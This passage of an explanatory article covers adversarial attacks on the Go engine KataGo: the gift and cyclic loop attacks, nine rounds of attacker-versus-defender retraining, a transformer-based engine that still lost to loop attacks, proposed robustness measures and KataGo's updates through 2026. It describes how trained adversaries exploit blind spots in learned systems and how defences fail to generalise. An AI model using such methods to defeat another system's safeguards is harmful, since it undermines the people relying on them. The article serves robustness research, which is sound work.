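Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack also requires a balance that becomes harder to maintain as KataGo searches more. If other moves are valuable, KataGo plays those and offers no gift. If none are, its search predicts that the opponent will accept the gift, follows that line and finds the heavy loss. The loop attack avoids this conflict because it works better the less KataGo searches around the loop.

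Pelrine's games fit this account. He beat the December network with the gift attack when it played without search. He prepared three places for a gift and kept his stones solid, so that KataGo would have few threats to use to get around superko. He declined one gift because KataGo could have answered with a threat to capture four stones. KataGo then revived two of his dead groups and resigned. When KataGo searched with 256 or 512 visits, he could still build the shapes, but it did not offer the stones. He also had to keep the score close, because reviving a group sometimes gained too little to win the game.

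The adversary won no games against Latest, even when Latest used only 4 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions as the December network. This suggests that the adversary had specialised in leading the December network into those positions, rather than exploited a weakness that only newer networks had.

KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the continuous adversary to the training in February 2024. The gift adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against that network, so it is unclear whether KataGo learned to take superko into account or only to avoid the gifts it had trained on.

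## Repeated retraining, a new kind of network, and engines since 2024

KataGo's developers added loop positions to its training by hand as people and adversaries found them. Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. They automated the contest between attacker and defender and ran it for nine rounds, and they trained a separate engine that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. Both engines still lost to attacks on loops.

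### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The contest began with Latest, the KataGo network of June 2022, and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. The victim trained until its win rate against the newest adversary stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the other 82% against itself.
2. The adversary then resumed its own training, this time against a frozen copy of the improved victim.

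The self-play games preserved the victim's general strength. In preliminary tests, networks often became much weaker when self-play supplied 80% or less of their training data, and they learned to beat the adversary more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more. The team aimed for about 90%. Making 82% of the games self-play produced roughly that share of the data, because the victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against an adversary.

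This method needs no Go expert to choose positions, because the victim encounters the loops by playing the adversary, but it needs more games than starting from hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues used only Tromp-Taylor rules, so the victims no longer had to learn different rules at the same time.

Each victim soon learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits per move. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against all of them. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, and they stayed vulnerable when they searched very little.

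Finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Over the nine rounds, training used 5,114 V100 GPU-days for the adversaries and 282 for the victims. The gap was wider in the fourth round, when the adversary took 1,195 GPU-days and the victim 8.

Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with 4,096 visits, the final victim was still far stronger than any human but about 107 rating points weaker than Latest. Latest won 66% of the games between them.

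The ninth adversary was a test of that victim, and no later victim trained against it. It won 59% of its games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when the victim used 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. Training this adversary and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the victim.

The ninth adversary descended from adversaries that had trained against each earlier victim, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that had access only to the final victim. The atari adversary, named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet specialised in loops. The stalling adversary, which opens the game with several passes, started from the finished cyclic adversary.

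| Adversary | Training compute relative to the final victim's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The victim's total compute in these comparisons includes the compute used to train the adversaries it trained against. Without that, the atari adversary's compute would be about 6% of the victim's total instead of 5%.

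The two new adversaries did not win simply by searching more than the victim. The stalling adversary did as well with 64 visits per move as with its usual 600, and the atari adversary still won 13% of its games with no search. More search did make the victim much harder to beat. Both adversaries eventually stopped improving, and the atari adversary could not beat the victim when it used 8,192 visits. The nine rounds may therefore have made the victim harder to attack for someone starting afresh, at least when it searches deeply. Two attempts are too few to be sure, and the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly learned to beat deep searches.

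The stalling adversary's results also depended on KataGo's conservativePass setting, which keeps the engine from treating its own pass as the end of the game. If the adversary plays Black and passes on its first move, White can pass too and win by komi on an empty board. The victim didn't do this because the setting was on. With the setting off, the attack no longer worked when the adversary played Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another attack on loops.

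### A trap with bamboo joints

The atari adversary's trap uses a common shape called a bamboo joint, shown here at the bottom edge of a larger board:

```
2   B  .  B
1   B  .  B
    a  b  c
```

White cannot separate the two pairs of stones by playing between them. If White plays b1 or b2, Black connects at the other point. Players normally regard the pairs as already connected.

The adversary gets the victim to build a large loop that includes several of these joints. To simplify, suppose that Black's loop is solid except for one joint, and that its last three liberties are the two points inside the joint and one point elsewhere. White plays inside the joint, which leaves two liberties. If Black connects, only one is left, and White fills it and captures the whole loop. The connection is unnecessary, because the stones on either side of the joint are already connected around the rest of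 the loop. Black should instead capture one of the loose white stones in atari.

FAR AI lists this as a qualitatively new strategy, but the research paper classifies it as a complex form of the cyclic attack. The paper's classification seems better, because the victim again loses a large loop that it could have saved with a simple capture.

### Why the defence did not carry over

The adversaries built different loops from round to round. In the second round, the group inside the loop was very large. From the fourth to the sixth, it was small, and the adversary placed it at the edge of its own territory, then let the victim come in and surround it. In the seventh and eighth, the inner group contained kos. The ninth adversary used a small diamond of stones, which the victim enclosed in a square.

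A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned about one kind of loop did not extend smoothly to the others.

The training did little to make the networks learn a general rule about loops. Once an adversary finds one kind of loop that works, it gains nothing by trying others. The victim then meets that kind thousands of times and can stop losing by learning to recognise it. Loops can differ in size, eyes, liberties, surrounding kos and the safety of the stones inside. Even eight such features with two possibilities each would give 256 combinations, and nine rounds might cover only nine of them. Self-play supplies plenty of variety in ordinary fights but very little in fights around a loop.

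Some protection did carry over. The continuous adversary, which Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the final victim. In the reverse test, the ninth adversary won 36% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits, even though it had never trained against that network and KataGo's developers had spent a year adding loops to the network's training.

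The defence may also have been less thorough than nine rounds suggest. The adversaries of the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against victims that used 16 or more visits, and the team stopped training them to save computation. The next victims therefore trained against weak attacks, and Tseng and colleagues are not sure how much this training helped. The victims of those three rounds were probably no safer than the rest, because the ninth adversary later beat all of them.

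### Replacing the convolutional network

David Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges loops because its convolutional network passes information from point to point and so counts the same liberties more than once. To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained an engine with a vision transformer, a kind of network first developed for images.

In a convolutional network, information needs many layers to cross the board. A transformer divides the board into patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them directly. For every patch, the layer computes three lists of numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j* is

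*a*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>m</sub> / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of each query and key, and the sum in the denominator runs over all patches. The layer then adds up the values *v*<sub>j</sub>, each multiplied by its weight, to update patch *i*. The formula contains no distance, so two stones on opposite sides of a loop can affect each other within a single layer.

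The new engine had 16 transformer layers and divided the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. A full-size board, padded with an extra row and column, made 100 patches. The engine received the same inputs as KataGo's own networks. It trained through self-play for the equivalent of 563 V100 GPU-days, using only Tromp-Taylor rules and none of KataGo's hand-picked positions.

With 32,768 visits per move, the team estimated the new engine's rating at 3863, just below the highest rating any human had reached, 3877. At 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3974. A version with 65,536 visits reached ninth place on the KGS server while running 64 search threads in parallel, which makes it faster but slightly weaker. It also won two of three games against professionals. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won the other by playing the Flying Dagger, an opening whose positions Wu had added to KataGo's training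 by hand. Without those positions, the new engine had developed a similar weakness. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game, and lost.

Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits. After 409 more V100 GPU-days of training against that engine, it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the 64-thread version by hand, and found this easier than the other attacks he reproduced against the defended engines.

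Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness. As a further test, the team trained a small convolutional network by the same method. The adversary that had specialised in the transformer beat this network too, so its attack did not depend on a peculiarity of transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that the transformer may be slightly more robust at the same strength.

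The engine also lost to the attack on a 13 by 13 board. It should do much better on small boards if the problem is that 16 layers are too few to judge a loop covering much of a full-size board. The team also built an 11 by 11 position in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the engine estimated White's winning chance at 79.9% on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. More search corrected the mistake in the original position, lowering the estimate to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. Tseng and colleagues think a slightly deeper network is unlikely to help, but they do not rule out that a much deeper one, or another design, would solve the problem.

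### What remains as an explanation

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. An engine that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games, without being pushed to explore positions where that method fails.

The transformer engine's training history fits this explanation. The team started with a small network and twice replaced it with a larger one that began with random weights. Each time, the vulnerability to loops dropped at the switch, then quickly rose again as the new network learned from the smaller network's games. The vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away with more training. This engine had trained only under Tromp-Taylor rules, so the mixture of rules in KataGo's training cannot be necessary for the weakness either.

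However, networks that learn from human games can have the same problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares two networks for the full-size board, both trained on a million games between players ranked 7 to 9 dan. One was purely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, alternated convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. On 24 published games by the cyclic adversary, the convolutional network's "attack probability" (the paper's term) was 70.44%, and ResTNet's was 23.91%.

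The high figure for the convolutional network suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play, perhaps because dangerous loops are rare in human games too. ResTNet's lower figure suggests that the network's design also matters. But both figures come from published games against a different engine. KataGo's retrained networks also did well against the old adversary, but then lost to a new one trained against them. A comparable test of ResTNet would need an adversary trained to beat it.

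These results are better explained by a shortage of varied loops in the training data, whether people or programs played the games, than by self-play or convolution alone. They don't show how far a better design could make up for that shortage.

### Measuring robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of an engine's robustness. The first is human robustness, which none of the defended engines had. An engine lacks it if a person of ordinary skill could have saved the games it lost.

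The second measure, training-compute robustness, is the cost of finding a successful attack. For an engine π that uses a fixed amount of computation per move, it is

*R*<sub>p</sub>(π) = the smallest *C* that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a share 1 − *p* of games

Here *C* is the computation used in training, and the adversary may not use more computation per move than the engine does. The atari adversary took 1,401 V100 days to train and won 81% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits, so *p* is 0.19. The victim's robustness at that level is therefore at most 1,401 V100 days. An experiment can only give an upper limit, because someone may later find an attack that takes less computation to train.

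The compute used to train an engine sets another limit, because repeating the training would produce an equal player, which should win half the games. Someone who has the engine's weights can get the same result without any training by copying them. The measure is therefore informative only if we specify what the attacker has access to. In these experiments, the attacker did not have access to the weights.

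The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly an engine's results improve when it searches more. Against the atari adversary, the final victim's win rate rose from 19% at 512 visits to 96% at 4,096. Against the ninth adversary, it rose only from 41% at 4,096 visits to 58% at 65,536. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each engine play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. Every defended engine needed a larger increase in search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy.

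An engine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An adversary trained with little compute could beat the final victim at 512 visits, but a moderate increase in search protected the victim from that adversary. That helps someone who can run the extra search, but an engine that plays quickly on a phone would remain vulnerable.

### Proposals for a stronger defence

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find them. They mention two methods that might reduce it. Relaxed adversarial training lets the attacker describe a dangerous situation without fully producing it, and latent adversarial training disturbs the network's internal activations instead of its input. Neither method guarantees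 that the attacks will be varied, and a large collection of similar loops might repeat the problem seen in the nine rounds.

Another proposal is to change how training generates the engine's opponents. A method called PSRO keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly adds a new one that does well against a mixture of the old ones. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, uses a different method, designed to produce play that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues hope that such training could discover the attack on loops and remove the weakness automatically, but they have not tried it in Go.

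A third possibility is to let the engine keep learning while it is under attack. All the adversaries trained against frozen engines. If the engine updated itself, the attacker would have to keep adapting to the changes. This would help an engine on a server more than a downloaded copy of KataGo, which anyone can keep unchanged and attack in private.

### KataGo since May 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024 and belongs to a series called b18. In the same month, the project began to release a larger series, b28. According to KataGo's update log, tests by users suggested that the b28 networks, though slower, would be stronger even with equal thinking time. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the b28 networks because that would have required merging a newer version of KataGo into their modified copy.

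The contributor hzyhhzy, with support from the company ZhiziGo, provided two more networks in 2026. The first, in March, was a b28 network trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The second, in April, was larger, and the project began using it for self-play. The training data now also included games supplied by ZhiziGo.

The largest change came on 29 July 2026, when KataGo 1.17.0 became the first official version to support transformers, which the developers described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Version 1.18.1 followed on 24 August, and self-play began switching to transformers around the same time. The log also includes "some rules fixes for data generation" in the 1.18 series but does not specify which rules. By mid-September, the developers suspected that training problems were keeping the transformers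 weaker than they should be. In November, KataGo's highest-rated network with a reliable rating was nevertheless a transformer.

The update log does not mention any change in how often self-play starts from loops, or any test of the new networks against the known attacks. KataGo's ratings cannot replace such a test, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. AI Sensei, a website that analyses players' games, claims in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. The announcement gives no figures and does not mention loops.

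It is hard to predict how the new transformers would do. ResTNet's results give some reason to expect an improvement, and KataGo's training included positions from several attacks before the switch. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. That engine was much weaker than KataGo and had never trained on hand-picked loops, so that result doesn't carry over to the new networks either.

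A match in July 2026 is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength than of its robustness. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. He had studied the engine for months, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. The report describes no attack on a loop or other known weakness. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. In 2023, by contrast, Pelrine, an amateur, used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot that he had given a nine-stone handicap.

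### No published retests

No published study appears to have tested the passing, cyclic or gift attack against a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. The big adversary's win rates therefore apply to that network and not necessarily to the KataGo of late 2026.

Later papers still cite the older results. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the original adversary's win rate of more than 97% against Latest. It also presents MADRID, a faster method that looks for a varied set of situations where an agent fails, without training an adversary. If MADRID works on full-size Go, it would address the two problems Tseng and colleagues had with their collection of attacks, which took too much computation to train and lacked variety.

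*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks as a reason to seek exact answers. Its solvers try to prove whether a group lives or dies, and save work by ignoring moves outside the area that affects the result. Such a proof would not depend on a network's evaluation of a loop. But in a cyclic attack, that area can cover much of the board and include the groups surrounding the loop, which would make a proof much harder to find.

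Running the existing adversaries against the new transformers would show whether KataGo still resists the attacks it has trained on. To find out whether it has learned to judge loops in general, researchers would also have to train a new adversary against it, as they did after each earlier defence. The modified KataGo program that runs the attacks already supports the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, but researchers would first have to adapt it to KataGo's newer official transformers.
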